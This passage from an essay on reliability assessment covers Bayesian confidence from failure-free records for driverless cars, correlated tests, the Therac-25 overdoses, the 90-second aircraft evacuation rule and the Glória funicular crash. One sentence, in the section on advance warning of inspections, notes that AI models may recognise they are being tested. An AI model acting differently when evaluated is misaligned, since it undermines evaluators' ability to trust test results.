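She started with odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the claim. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so she needs a likelihood ratio of just over 2 from the record. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. If she had started only 10% confident, she would need a ratio of 171, which takes 476 million miles.

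The method does not eliminate the 275-million-mile problem. In the 69-million-mile case, most of the final confidence comes from the initial 90%, which itself needs evidence. With this method, no amount of driving can support a claim that the car is safer than the makers' target, because the assessor stated no belief about anything better. The method also requires far more miles once people have died. For the claim that needed about 5 billion miles in the RAND analysis, an assessor who starts 90% confident needs 79 billion miles if there have been 43 deaths, compared with 6.4 billion under a prior that treats every death rate as equally likely.

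Salako and Muhammad show how much the unstated details of a prior can matter. They started with the prior that treats all probabilities of failure as equally likely. They kept only a few facts about it, such as the one-in-10,000 chance that the probability of failure is below one in 10,000, and let the rest be as unfavourable as possible. An assessor then needed 46,861 failure-free demands, instead of 4,602, to be 99% confident that the next 46 would also be failure-free.

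An assessor who tries to be cautious can still be too optimistic. The worst prior depends on the question, and Zhao and colleagues warn that using the worst prior for one question to answer another will err towards optimism. A lack of detail in the record can cause a similar mistake. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to override a car's driving software. In their example, the monitor makes two false alarms and misses two hazards in 50,000 decisions, but a coarse log would record only the total of four failures. They find that even an assessor who tries to use such data conservatively may reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

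The same framework applies to software updates. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, enough for 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If she is 99% sure, Zhao and colleagues calculate that it needs about 19 million miles of its own. If she is 80% sure, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed, because she has direct grounds for trusting the old version to meet its target but trusts the new one only by comparison. A company that updates its software every few weeks therefore can't just add up the miles of all its versions.

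### The value of possibly having no faults

Some systems are simple enough that they may contain no design faults, and this possibility greatly affects long-range predictions. If a system has probability P of being fault-free, its chance of never failing because of its design is at least P, however long it runs. Expressing everything known about the system as an upper limit on its failure rate loses this information, because even a tiny rate makes failure almost certain eventually.

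Bishop and colleagues calculate the most pessimistic prediction for a given P and a given failure-free record. The worst case is a fault that causes failures at an intermediate rate, because a frequent one would probably have appeared already and a very rare one poses little danger in the period ahead. With P at 90% and a future five times as long as the record, the worst fault would have had about a 31% chance of appearing so far and has about an 84% chance of appearing in that future. The overall chance of a future without failure is still 94%. Treating all failure rates as equally likely instead gives t ÷ (t + s), which is only 17%.

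| Length of future operation, compared with the failure-free record | P needed for 95% confidence of no mishap | P needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 50% | 86% |
| Equal | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times | 95% | 99% |

The record helps in the upper rows, where 50% or 82% confidence at the start becomes 95% confidence about the period ahead. It adds almost nothing in the bottom row, where the period ahead is a hundred times longer than the record. To be 95% confident about that period, one must already be about 95% confident that the system has no faults.

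### Growing a fleet in stages

These results suggest a way to introduce a system that nobody can prove safe beforehand. The operator starts with a few vehicles, and each period without a mishap supports somewhat more operation in the next. Bishop and colleagues call this bootstrapping confidence. Their "confidence horizon" is how much further the fleet can run before the chance of a mishap exceeds a chosen limit.

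If the limit is 5% and P is 92%, the horizon is five times the operation so far. With a constant number of vehicles, two months without failure justify the next ten. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so the fleet reaches the horizon sooner. Total operation is then six times its past value (the past plus five times the past), but the elapsed time is only √6, or about 2.45, times as long. After one failure-free year, the horizon is therefore about another year and five months.

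The operator can keep this margin from becoming too small by adjusting how fast the fleet grows. In one example, a company runs five industrial vehicles for two years and then adds ten a month, which reduces the horizon to ten months. If the company adds only three a month for the first year of production, the horizon never falls below 15.4 months. If all goes well, the margin recovers as the larger fleet accumulates operating experience. Ordinary cars on public roads are a harder case, because nobody can have much confidence that they are fault-free. Bishop and colleagues use an approximation for these cars that holds only for a short initial period with a small test fleet.

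Philip Koopman, an automated-vehicle safety engineer, objects to this approach in his talk *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance* (2022). He argues that it exposes other road users to undue risk, whether it relies on mishap-free testing alone or on the belief that the system is "probably perfect". He sees the same problem in phased releases of software updates, and suggests basing the bootstrapping on the safety case instead of vehicle testing.

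The mathematics supports part of Koopman's objection. The 5% limit holds only if the 92% value for P is justified. If P should have been 50%, an operator who extends operation to five times the record could face up to a 35% risk of a mishap. Bishop and colleagues themselves give reason to worry about such figures, citing two expensively developed systems that went into service with serious faults. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first version of the Ariane 5 rocket's control system was certain to destroy the rocket. But Koopman's objection would apply at least as strongly to putting a large fleet on the road at once. Releasing vehicles in stages limits how many people a mistake about P can harm before a mishap reveals it, though it cannot show that the first vehicles were safe enough to release.

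### When more successes lower confidence

All the calculations so far assume that tests are independent, but they may not be. The tests may all be easy in the same way, like the mechanics' spring checks on the brake. The procedure for checking the software's answers may be wrong, so that failures are counted as successes. Inputs that trigger a fault may also arrive in clusters, with long gaps between them.

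Salako and Zhao represent doubt about whether tests are independent with a model that has two unknowns, the probability of failure on demand, x, and the probability that one failure is followed by another, λ. If λ equals x, tests are independent and the system passes n tests with probability (1 − x)^n. If λ equals 1, a system that passes the first test passes all the rest, so it passes any number of tests with probability 1 − x. For a system that fails slightly more than once in 10,000 demands, that probability is about 99.99%, whether there are ten tests or ten million.

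In a simplified example, an assessor wants to know whether a system fails no more than once in 10,000 demands. She is 75% confident that it meets a stricter goal, such as one failure in 100,000 or no faults at all. She also gives a 5% probability to the tests being strongly linked. The worst case is that the system fails just over once in 10,000 demands in the remaining 25% of her belief, and that the 5% lies within that 25%. The table gives her confidence that the system meets the one-in-10,000 requirement.

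| Failure-free tests | Independence assumed, goal of 1 in 100,000 | 5% doubt, goal of 1 in 100,000 | 5% doubt, goal of no faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% | 86% |
| 35,000 | 99% | 90% | 93% |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 85% | 94% |
| 300,000 | over 99.9% | 43% | 94% |
| 500,000 | over 99.9% | 9% | 94% |

If the assessor has a 5% doubt that the tests are independent and the goal is one failure in 100,000, her confidence peaks at about 90% and then falls towards zero. It rises at first because a bad system would probably have failed by then if the tests were independent. After several hundred thousand tests, even a system that meets the goal should have failed a few times, so the only remaining explanation for the clean record is that the tests were linked. Conservative confidence is the lowest confidence consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs. Salako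 and Zhao prove that it always falls to zero eventually if she allows any chance that the tests are positively linked and has a continuous prior distribution for the failure probability.

The proof that a clean result must count in favour of safety applied only if a failure would have lowered confidence, and here a failure could raise it. After 100,000 clean tests, one failure would show that the tests were capable of producing one. With these numbers fixed, it would raise her confidence from 85% to over 99.9%. If an assessor instead recalculated the worst prior after a failure, each failure would greatly increase the amount of testing required. Even so, Salako and Zhao (2022) find in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* that a record with some failures can eventually support more confidence than one with none.

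A system that may be fault-free escapes the collapse, because an endless run of successes is exactly what such a system would produce. More clean tests therefore never count against it. They still can't distinguish it from a faulty system whose tests are perfectly linked, so confidence levels off. If θ is the initial probability that the system has no faults, φ the initial probability that the tests are positively linked, and b the required limit on the failure probability, then Salako and Zhao show that conservative confidence approaches

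θ ÷ [θ + (1 − b)φ]

With θ at 75%, φ at 5% and b at one in 10,000, this is about 94%. To go higher, the assessor needs a different kind of evidence. She might plant known faults in a copy of the software and see whether the tests detect them, which could reduce φ directly. Salako and Zhao think that a nuclear protection system may be simple enough to have no faults, but that nobody can expect this of a driverless car's software.

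## What testing under realistic conditions requires

Thirty successful stops support the limit of one in ten on the brake's probability of failure only for stops under similar conditions. The limit may not hold if the cable breaks in January, with ice on the rail and the brake's grease stiff from the cold. No test copies a real emergency in every detail, but most details, such as the color of the car, don't affect braking. A test is realistic to the extent that it matches the operating conditions that could change the outcome.

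Engineers need some knowledge of how the system might fail in order to decide what could change the outcome. For most safety equipment, they need to consider at least the six factors in this table, which compares the mechanics' spring check with a real cable break.

| What has to match | The spring check | A real cable break |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Empty car on level track | Up to a full car on the steepest stretch |
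| Environment | Dry rail in the station | Rain, ice or leaves on the rail |
| Users | A mechanic who knows the brake | Whoever is on duty, and frightened passengers |
| State of wear | Freshly cleaned and greased | Anything up to a year since the last service |
| Combined faults | Everything else works | The loose cable may have damaged the brake |
| Advance warning | Everyone knows the date | None |

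People tend to test one piece of equipment at a time, so they can easily overlook combined faults. But the event that makes safety equipment necessary often damages it too. On Piper Alpha, the explosion stopped anyone from reaching the fire pumps.

Advance warning of an inspection matters because mechanics who know the date can grease the brake the day before. The inspector then learns how the brake works just after a service, which may differ from how it works in an ordinary week. Evaluators of AI models have a similar problem when a model recognises that it is being tested.

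### Typical tests and worst-case tests

Typical-case tests sample conditions in proportion to how often they occur in real use, so a run of them supports a claim about how often the system will fail in ordinary service. A worst-case test uses the hardest conditions the system should withstand. It supports the claim that the system can cope with those conditions and with any that are easier in every relevant way.

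Suppose 5% of emergency stops happen on a wet rail, and a bad brake always holds on a dry rail but fails half the time on a wet one. The brake would fail in 2.5% of all emergency stops, but it would have a 47% chance of passing thirty typical tests, because only one or two of them would be on a wet rail. Its chance of passing thirty wet tests is about one in a billion.

If the brake passes thirty wet tests, the rule of three limits its failure probability on a wet rail to about one in ten. If 5% of stops are on wet rails, those stops can then add at most half a percentage point to the overall failure probability. The inspector has to get the 5% figure from another source, such as weather records, because worst-case tests don't measure how common the worst case is.

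Choosing the worst case can also be difficult. A full car on a steep, wet slope is the hardest to stop. But a brake strong enough to stop it will stop a nearly empty car on a dry rail much more abruptly and may throw the passengers to the floor, so the railway needs to test both cases.

### The Therac-25

The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, and some of them died. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*.

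The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. To make X-rays, it used an electron beam about a hundred times stronger, and a turntable moved a metal target into the beam's path. If the machine fired the strong beam with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient received an enormous dose. On the earlier Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks prevented this. For the Therac-25, AECL reused some of the older software and relied on software for much of the protection that the interlocks had provided.

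The older machine, the Therac-20, had no record of such overdoses, but that record reflected the software and the interlocks working together. After the accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiotherapy centre in Chicago, investigated why his Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students began using it. This sometimes happened three times a week, then stopped for months. Borger found that the students were editing treatment settings in unusual ways and triggering the same software fault that had overdosed patients in Tyler, Texas. The software had been failing all along, but the Therac-20's protective circuits had shut the machine down before it could overdose a patient.

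In Tyler, an experienced operator triggered the fault. She typed "x" for X-rays out of habit, moved the cursor back, changed it to "e" for electrons and finished within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, so the software did not register the change. Slower typists never saw the problem, and the hospital had treated more than 500 patients over two years before the first accident there. An AECL engineer could reproduce the fault only after learning how fast the operator had typed. Testers working carefully through the menus would have matched the load and environment of real use, but not the speed of an experienced operator.

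AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out software errors, partly because the company thought extensive testing had reduced them. According to Leveson and Turner, AECL's quality assurance manager told a meeting of users that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours. When they questioned him, he said he meant 2,700 hours of use. Even if the software had never failed in those hours, the rule of three would have excluded only failure rates above about one in 900 hours, and only for that kind of use.

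AECL also misjudged its repairs. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers could not reproduce the failure. They suspected a faulty switch, changed the hardware and claimed that this made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The machine at the hospital in Yakima, Washington, received these changes in September and overdosed a patient in December, as Leveson and Turner recount.

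A company that wants to rely on the record of an older machine with hardware interlocks can disconnect them on a test machine, with no patient present, and count how often the software issues a dangerous command. It can also treat every blown fuse as a possible software failure. The issue persisted after the Therac-25. Some thirty years after the accidents, Leveson wrote in her retrospective *The Therac-25* that software often controls the hardware backups engineers still use.

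### How much detail a record needs

Borger solved the puzzle because he noticed who was using the machine when the fuses blew. A log that only counted blown fuses would not have helped him. In an August 2026 study of the monitor that can override a driverless car's software, Salako and Muhammad estimated how much missing details like this can distort a safety assessment.

The study compares two assessors of a monitor. One has a log that records whether each error was a false alarm or a missed hazard, while the other has only the total number of errors. Both use conservative Bayesian inference. They start 90% confident that the monitor errs in no more than about one in nine billion decisions, and need to reach 95% confidence that it meets a looser limit.

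As long as the monitor makes no errors, the two assessors need the same number of decisions, because there is nothing to label. But suppose the monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. The assessor with the coarse log then needs about ten billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while the assessor with the labelled log needs about ten trillion, a thousand times as many.

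That comparison assumes that the assessor can rule out a monitor that makes only one kind of error. If she can't, she must allow that a good monitor might sometimes miss a hazard but never raise a false alarm. In the worst case, all her confidence rests on the monitor being of that kind. A single false alarm then proves that it isn't, and no amount of further success will restore her confidence. An assessor who knows only that one failure occurred, but not which kind, can't see the contradiction, so he remains more confident than he should be. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every way the errors could divide between the two kinds (three calculations for two errors) and using the lowest result.

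These numbers are upper limits on the damage, not forecasts. The worst prior depends on which error turned up, so no real assessor could have chosen it beforehand. The scenarios are illustrations that use no data from a real fleet, and they don't connect errors per decision to crashes per mile. The model counts a near miss as a success and makes the strong assumption that the labels are correct. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, analysts have to simulate what would have happened without the braking to tell whether it was a false alarm.

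The study also shows how narrowly a record has to specify its operating conditions. One of its examples covers city driving by day, on dry roads, at junctions with traffic lights, at 10 to 15 metres per second, with a single version of the software. A car that speeds up from 14.9 to 15.1 metres per second no longer meets these conditions.

### The ninety-second evacuation

Aircraft evacuation is a rare case in which the law lists the conditions for a realistic test. In 1965 an airliner crashed while landing at Salt Lake City, and 43 people died after a ruptured fuel line started a fire. Two years later the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began requiring manufacturers to show that everyone could leave a new model within 90 seconds. The rule covers aircraft with more than 44 passenger seats.

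The Code of Federal Regulations' *Appendix J to Part 25* sets the current conditions for evacuation demonstrations. The aircraft must be full, with near-darkness outside and only its emergency lighting inside. Participants may use only one exit in each pair, and nobody on board may know beforehand which ones. The manufacturer may not rehearse the evacuation, and nobody may take part who has been in a similar demonstration in the previous six months. At least 40% of the passengers must be female, at least 35% must be over 50, and at least 15% must be women over 50. Passengers carry three life-size dolls to represent infants. Before the start, staff scatter about half the average amount of carry-on bags, blankets and pillows in the aisles and near the exits. Timing ends when the last person reaches the ground.

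The aircraft evacuation test reproduces many of the conditions that matter, including load, darkness, blocked exits and some of the surprise, but it doesn't reflect the range of real passengers. Everyone must be in "normal health", so the test doesn't show how long a wheelchair user would need. It requires dolls to represent children, but no real children. Bags lie on the floor as obstacles, but nobody has to stop and pull one out of a locker. There is no smoke, the aircraft stands level on its wheels, and people who know they are safe have little reason to panic.

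The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Process for Updating Its Aircraft Evacuation Standards Lacks Data Collection* (2020), an audit by the US Transportation Department's own watchdog, compared the rule with what happens in practice. The auditors read 40 investigations of evacuations between 2008 and 2018. In 12 of them, crew members said that passengers had taken their bags or tried to. Only seven contained enough information to work out how long the evacuation took, with times from 57 seconds to about five minutes. Five of the seven were accidents:

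| Flight | People on board | Evacuation time | Passengers and bags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic International 405 (2015) | 101 | 1 min 48 s | Tried to take them |
| American Airlines 383 (2016) | 170 | 2 min 11 s | Took them |
| British Airways 2276 (2015) | 170 | 2 min 32 s | Not listed as a factor |
| US Airways 1549 (2009) | 155 | 3 min | Tried to take them |
| Delta 1086 (2015) | 132 | 5 min | Took them |

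All five took longer than 90 seconds. Bags were part of the problem, but in most of these accidents the cockpit and cabin crews also failed to communicate properly.

The FAA replied that these times have no bearing on certification. It called the 90-second standard a benchmark under fixed conditions, and said that what matters in a real accident is whether people can get out in the time they have. It also cited its other rules on fire-resistant materials, floor lighting and stronger seats, which give passengers more time. Its officials had told the auditors that a demonstration must be repeatable, and that real evacuations vary too much for any test to copy them safely.

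The FAA is right that a slow evacuation in one accident doesn't refute a test done under other conditions, but the difference in conditions also limits what a pass can show. Passing a repeatable test supports the claim that an aircraft model empties as quickly as others have under the same conditions, but not that a full load of real passengers will get out of a burning aircraft in 90 seconds. To support the 90-second claim, the FAA would need to know how much time bags, smoke and frailty add. The auditors found that it had done little or no research on passengers' bags and was not systematically collecting data from real evacuations.

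### The cabin trials and the 2024 law

Airlines have fitted seats closer together while Americans have grown heavier. According to the DOT Office of Inspector General, the average American gained more than 30 pounds between 1960 and 2016. In 2018 Congress told the FAA to set minimum seat dimensions. The FAA had earlier told a passengers' group that manufacturers had run full demonstrations of the Boeing 737-300 and the Airbus 320 with every seat at a pitch of 28 inches (the distance from a point on one seat to the same point on the seat in front). When the Inspector General's office checked the reports, it found that the demonstrations of both aircraft had used larger pitches.

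The FAA ran its own trials between November 2019 and January 2020. According to its report, it recruited 775 people, of whom 718 took part, in 12 groups, in up to four evacuations each from a cabin simulator. The researchers varied seat pitch between 28 and 34 inches and seat width between 16 and 18 inches. They expected seat size to make little difference, because passengers spend longer queuing in the aisle and at the exit than getting out of their row. The results matched this expectation, and the researchers concluded that current seating should not impede evacuation for 99% of Americans.

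For safety reasons, the trials excluded anyone under 18, over 60 or with physical limitations. According to Travel Weekly's *FAA: Today's airline cabins do not impede evacuations*, Steve Dickson, then head of the FAA, called the results "useful, but not necessarily definitive" for all populations.

The National Academies' *Peer Review of the Federal Aviation Administration's Study* (2025) found that the design and results of the trials did not support the 99% conclusion. It accepted the safety reasons for the exclusions but noted that even the participants were younger than they should have been. Its main objection was that the researchers had tried to recruit a group that resembled the American public, and so had tested something like a typical flight, while the law was prompted by concern about unusual flights with many large passengers in narrow rows. The trials had shown that people with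 larger girths tended to get out more slowly. A group chosen to include many large people, seated together in some trials and apart in others, would have tested whether their delays add up. The review also considered that participants may have improved with practice, since they repeated the exercise.

By the time of that review, the U.S. Congress had already asked for a broader investigation. *Public Law 118–63* (2024) gave the FAA until 16 May 2025 to study evacuation standards. Section 365 requires the study to assess factors including passengers' age, height, weight and disabilities, whether they can speak or understand English, their carry-on bags and the size of their seats. The FAA must also recommend safe ways to test how well disabled passengers can evacuate.

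In July 2025 an American Airlines aircraft caught fire at Denver, and passengers went down the evacuation slides carrying backpacks and suitcases. Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the FAA how long this and two other recent evacuations had taken, how many people had carried bags, and where the overdue study was. That September the agency advised airlines to review how they prepare for evacuations (AirlineGeeks, *FAA Tells Airlines to Reevaluate Evacuation Preparations*, 2025). On 15 May 2026, nearly a year after the deadline, Senators Duckworth and Baldwin (2026) were still asking for an update on Section 365. They had also heard that several large airlines were flying twin-aisle aircraft without a flight attendant at every floor-level exit.

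NATA's *FAA Proposes Updates to Transport Airplane Certification Standards* (2026) describes an FAA proposal to add to its rules for large aircraft some evacuation provisions that the agency has until now handled through exemptions and special conditions. But as of the start of September 2026, the conditions of the 90-second evacuation demonstration had not changed since 2004.

### The harm that realistic tests can do

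The FAA made its 2004 changes to evacuation demonstrations because someone had been seriously hurt in one in 1991. It had proposed the idea in *Revision of Emergency Evacuation Demonstration Procedures To Improve Participant Safety* (1995). Manufacturers may now inflate the slides and open the exits before the start, as long as they account for the time this would have taken. The agency also cites the risk of injury as its reason for keeping smoke out of demonstrations and for not measuring the effect of bags. An earlier task force had recommended an age mix less prone to injury. Frail people are slower to evacuate and easier to injure, so a realistic test is most likely to hurt the passengers it most needs to include.

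Testing under realistic conditions can kill people as well as injure them. In 2001 the UK's Marine Accident Investigation Branch reviewed ten years of accidents involving lifeboats and their launching gear, and counted 12 deaths and 87 injuries among seafarers carrying out drills and tests.

A rough calculation can show whether a test is worth its risk. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the funicular brake is unsafe, a test would catch an unsafe brake 90% of the time, the cable has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking in the coming year, and a runaway car would kill all sixty people in it. The test saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.001 × 60 lives over the year, or about 0.001. If it has more than about a 1 in 900 chance of killing a tester, it will on average kill more people than it saves that year. The result depends heavily on the 2% figure, which the manager and the inspector disagree about.

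Some tests destroy what they test, as when an engineer fires an airbag to see whether it works. She can fire a sample and rely on the rest being similar, but by the rule of three, she would have to fire about 3,000 without a failure to be 95% confident that no more than one in a thousand of the others would fail. The manager's complaint that a full test might bend the rail is a milder version of this problem, since even a successful stop wears the pads.

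A critic could also keep asking for more conditions indefinitely. Testing every combination of ten conditions with five possible values each would take 5^10 tests, nearly ten million. A few dozen well-chosen tests can include every pair of values, which would catch faults that need only two conditions to coincide. The fault in Tyler might have been one of these, since it needed an edit to the settings and a fast typist. But testers can only include conditions they have thought of. The overdose at Yakima in 1987 came from a different fault in the Therac-25. A counter in the software returned to zero on every 256th pass through a set-up routine, and the software then skipped a safety check. An operator who pressed a button at that moment could fire the beam with the turntable in the wrong position. A tester could have tried every treatment setting at every speed without pressing the button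 at that moment.

Saying that a test was not realistic enough can't be a sufficient objection, or no system could ever pass. A critic should name a condition and give some reason to think it could change the outcome. Passengers' bags easily meet that standard, because crews have reported them in many accidents.

### Safer substitutes for a full test

It often helps to ask which parts of a test need real people. On the funicular, sandbags can reproduce the weight of sixty passengers without putting anyone at risk. A ship's crew can likewise test the strength of a lifeboat's hooks with weights. An evacuation is harder to test this way, because how people behave is a large part of what the manufacturer wants to learn.

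Engineers can also test components separately and combine the results. The Code of Federal Regulations lets the FAA accept a combination of analysis and testing instead of a full evacuation if the data would be equivalent. A manufacturer might measure how fast people pass through a new door and down its slide, then calculate how many could leave in 90 seconds. This spares hundreds of volunteers the risk of a full evacuation. It has also become the usual method. The DOT Office of Inspector General found nine analyses and two full demonstrations between 2010 and 2017. Manufacturers used 19 of the 29 analyses in the auditors' sample to raise the number of seats. Boeing, for example, added a pair of exits to the 777 and increased its capacity from 440 to 550.

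The auditors' examples show how such an argument can go wrong. In 2018 the FAA approved a model partly on the basis of a demonstration from 1974. One manufacturer calculated a time under 90 seconds using door data about 12 years old, although available data about three years old gave a time over 90 seconds. Another left the flight attendants' exit times out of two analyses because their sweep of the cabin had lengthened the original evacuation. Better record-keeping could prevent these mistakes, but testing the parts separately would still leave their interaction unproved. A door that lets people through quickly when they arrive in a steady stream may still jam if two rows of passengers with suitcases reach it together.

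Computer models can represent that interaction, and can add smoke, panic and disability without hurting anyone. But someone has to check a model against real events before relying on it. In 2020 the FAA was looking into a computer model of evacuations but lacked the validated accident and demonstration data it required, and it had never certified an aircraft by this method. The National Academies suggest combining simulations with small trials that measure how long people of different sizes take to leave their row. This seems a sensible way to get the missing data, but it leaves everything outside the range of the data unproved. Data to check a model are usually missing for the cases that would be most dangerous to test. A model that correctly predicts how healthy adults behave in clear air may still be wrong about families in smoke.

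Unannounced drills show how the people on duty behave when they have not prepared, and whether they have left the equipment ready for use. The railway couldn't release a car with passengers aboard, but it could release one loaded with sandbags without warning its staff. Even so, staff usually realise within a minute or so that they are in a drill, and they know that nobody will die if they are slow. A drill also leaves the surroundings undamaged. An unannounced fire drill on Piper Alpha, on a day when the pumps were on manual, would have shown that someone had to go to the pumps to start them, but not whether that person could reach them in a real fire.

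## Emergency equipment that has never been used in an emergency

People notice most faults in machinery that is in use because it stops working. If the funicular's motor seizes, the car doesn't leave the station. But the car runs normally with a seized backup brake, so nobody finds out until someone tests the brake or the cable breaks. Engineers call this a hidden fault.

Designers can sometimes turn a hidden fault into an obvious one. On trains with automatic air brakes, pressure in a pipe along the train keeps the brakes released, so the train stops if the pipe bursts, and somebody has to mend it. Worn brake pads still go unnoticed until a driver brakes hard.

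### How long a fault stays hidden

Suppose that hidden faults arise in the brake at a constant rate of λ per year. Every T years, mechanics carry out a proof test that finds any fault, and they repair whatever they find. Just after a test, the brake works. After a further t years, the probability that it has a fault is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt when λt is small. The cable is equally likely to break at any moment between two tests, so the average probability of failure on demand, with the integral running from 0 to T, is

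(1/T) ∫ λt dt = λT/2

The formula divides by 2 because a fault arises, on average, halfway between tests and remains until the next one. If λ is 0.02 a year, or one fault in fifty years, and the equipment is tested yearly, the average probability that it is faulty is 1%. The probability rises from zero just after a test to 2% just before the next, and testing twice as often halves the average.

The railway can estimate the failure rate λ only from tests and demands. By the rule of three, thirty yearly tests without a fault give an upper bound on λ of about 0.1 a year, so the upper bound on the average probability of failure on demand is about 5%.

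### Faults that the test cannot find

The spring check on level track would find a seized lever but not badly worn pads. Let C be the fraction of faults that a test finds. Those faults stay hidden for T/2 years on average, as before. The rest accumulate until somebody replaces the brake, after a life of L years. The average becomes

CλT/2 + (1 − C)λL/2

If the failure rate λ is 0.02 a year, the equipment is tested yearly over a thirty-year life, and each test can detect a fraction C = 0.6 of faults, then detectable faults contribute 0.6% (the first term) and undetectable ones contribute 12% (the second). A test that misses 40% of faults therefore raises the average probability of failure from 1% to roughly 12%. The standard IEC 61508 includes a similar formula for imperfect proof tests.

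The approximation is slightly too high over long periods because it counts new faults in a brake that already has one. This table gives the approximate and more exact results for the thirty-year brake.

| Testing over thirty years | Simple formula | More exact figure |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly test that finds every fault | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Yearly test that finds 60% of faults | 12.6% | 11.6% |
| Monthly test that finds 60% of faults | 12.1% | 11.1% |
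| Yearly test that finds 90% of faults | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Yearly test that finds 60%, plus a complete test every five years | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| No tests | 30% | 25% |

Doing the easy test monthly instead of yearly makes almost no difference to the risk, but adding a complete test every five years cuts it by more than three quarters. If the budget is limited, the manager should spend it on a few complete tests rather than on more frequent easy ones. The brake that gets only the easy yearly test also becomes steadily less reliable, which the average doesn't show. By the end of its thirtieth year, it has about a 22% chance of being useless, even if it has passed all thirty tests.

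C is hard to measure. Engineers usually list the ways the equipment could fail, estimate how common each is, and mark the ones the test would reveal. They could also put known faults into a spare brake and see which the mechanics find. If C turned out to be 0.5 instead of 0.6, the simple formula would give 15.5%. That error of three percentage points is several times larger than the whole contribution from the faults the test can find.

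Tests can also cause faults. If a mechanic forgets to reconnect a lever after one test in 200, and nobody notices until the next test, the average chance that the equipment won't work rises by half a percentage point, however often the railway tests it.

A second backup brake helps less when some faults affect both brakes. If the two brakes develop faults independently, and mechanics test both completely every year, the average probability that both have failed is (λT)²/3, or about one in 7,500. If 10% of faults affect both brakes at once, perhaps because a mechanic fitted bad pads to both, the probability rises to about one in 900.

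### The Glória funicular

Both formulas assume that the equipment worked when it was new. λ does not describe a brake that was always too weak for its job, because the fault did not arise during service. If D is the probability that the brake could never have worked, and none of the tests would reveal this, then the probability of failure on demand is at least D. Frequent testing and careful maintenance do not reduce D.

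On 3 September 2025, a cable broke on the Glória funicular in Lisbon, and 16 people died. The best early account of the machinery is the *Nota Informativa Abertura de Investigação* (2025) that GPIAAF, Portugal's bureau for air and rail accidents, published three days later. The funicular had two cars, each weighing about 14 tonnes empty, on a street with an average slope of 18%. A cable round a wheel at the top connected them, so that the descending car balanced the climbing one. The cars' motors only had to overcome friction and any difference in passenger weight.

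The cable broke away at its attachment to the upper car after the cars had moved about six metres. The driver of that car immediately applied the air brake and the hand brake, but it kept accelerating. After about 170 metres it left the rails on a bend and struck buildings. GPIAAF found that the brakes, as configured, could not stop moving cars unless the cable was balancing their weight, so they could not serve as a backup if the cable failed.

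Some of the emergency equipment did work. A device at the top wheel detected the loss of tension and cut the power to the cars. According to the same note, this should have applied the air brakes at full force, but Majumdar (2025), in *Lisbon funicular crash cable was substandard*, reported that the power cut left the air brake unable to work. The investigators' tests may resolve this disagreement. Glória would have passed a test that only checked whether a slack cable cut the power, because that test would not have measured whether the brakes were strong enough.

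The air brake was the main brake for both normal service and emergencies, and the drivers used it every day. ECO's *Elevador da Glória. Cabo não estava certificado para o transporte de pessoas* (2025) reports that the cars had made 53 journeys on the day of the accident. At that rate, they would have made nearly 18,000 journeys since the operator, Carris, last changed the cable 337 days earlier.

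A rough calculation shows why those journeys gave little evidence of how the brakes would perform in an emergency. While the cable is intact, the empty cars balance each other, and the brakes have to hold only the difference in passenger weight. If one car carries 42 people at 70 kilograms each and the other is almost empty, that difference is about 3 tonnes. When the cable parted, the upper car had 27 people aboard, and its brakes alone had to hold about 16 tonnes on the same slope. That is more than five times the greatest imbalance in normal service, ignoring friction and the weight of the cable.

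Nobody seems to have tested the brakes under that load beforehand. The BBC's *Lisbon funicular crash initial report reveals litany of failings* says the investigators' preliminary report, published on 20 October 2025, found that the emergency brake system "was never tested in advance". RTP's *Relatório preliminar do Elevador da Glória paira sobre sessão da Assembleia Municipal* says only that nobody had tested the emergency brakes properly. Portugal Resident's *Not fit to take passengers* cites a newspaper report that no one could remember a test. These accounts do not rule out a lighter test, such as one on a car still attached to its cable, but such a test would have had almost no chance of revealing the problem.

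### What the staff believed

The preliminary report, which Carris' *Relatório Preliminar do GPIAAF sobre o Acidente no Ascensor da Glória* (2025) quotes at length, found that several technicians and other workers believed that the brakes could not stop the cars without the cable and that safety depended entirely on it. For this reason, they took great care of the cable and limited its use to 600 days, far less than its expected life. But their belief never led to a formal reassessment of the system's safety.

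Replacing the cable early is a sensible precaution if one distrusts the brakes, because they are then less likely to be needed. It also removes opportunities to learn whether the distrust is justified, and a manager who looks only at the accident record will see decades of success. The precaution failed at Glória because the cable broke little more than halfway through its permitted life.

Carris answered that the staff had never passed this belief on to its board or made any technical proposal about it, and that no one had reported complaints about maintenance. The board may well have known nothing, but then its lack of bad news was poor evidence that the brakes worked, because the people with reason to doubt them had not told the people who could have ordered a test. Carlos Neves, a mechanical engineer who spoke to the news site Observador for *Este elevador morreu*, distinguished an emergency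 system, which Glória apparently had, from a redundant one, which still works after the main system fails.

### Inspections that could not see the break

The early note said that maintenance was up to date and that a visual inspection that morning had found nothing wrong with the cable or the brakes. By October the investigators had evidence that nobody had done the day's inspections at the recorded times. According to ECO, they also found that the maintenance records did not match the work actually done.

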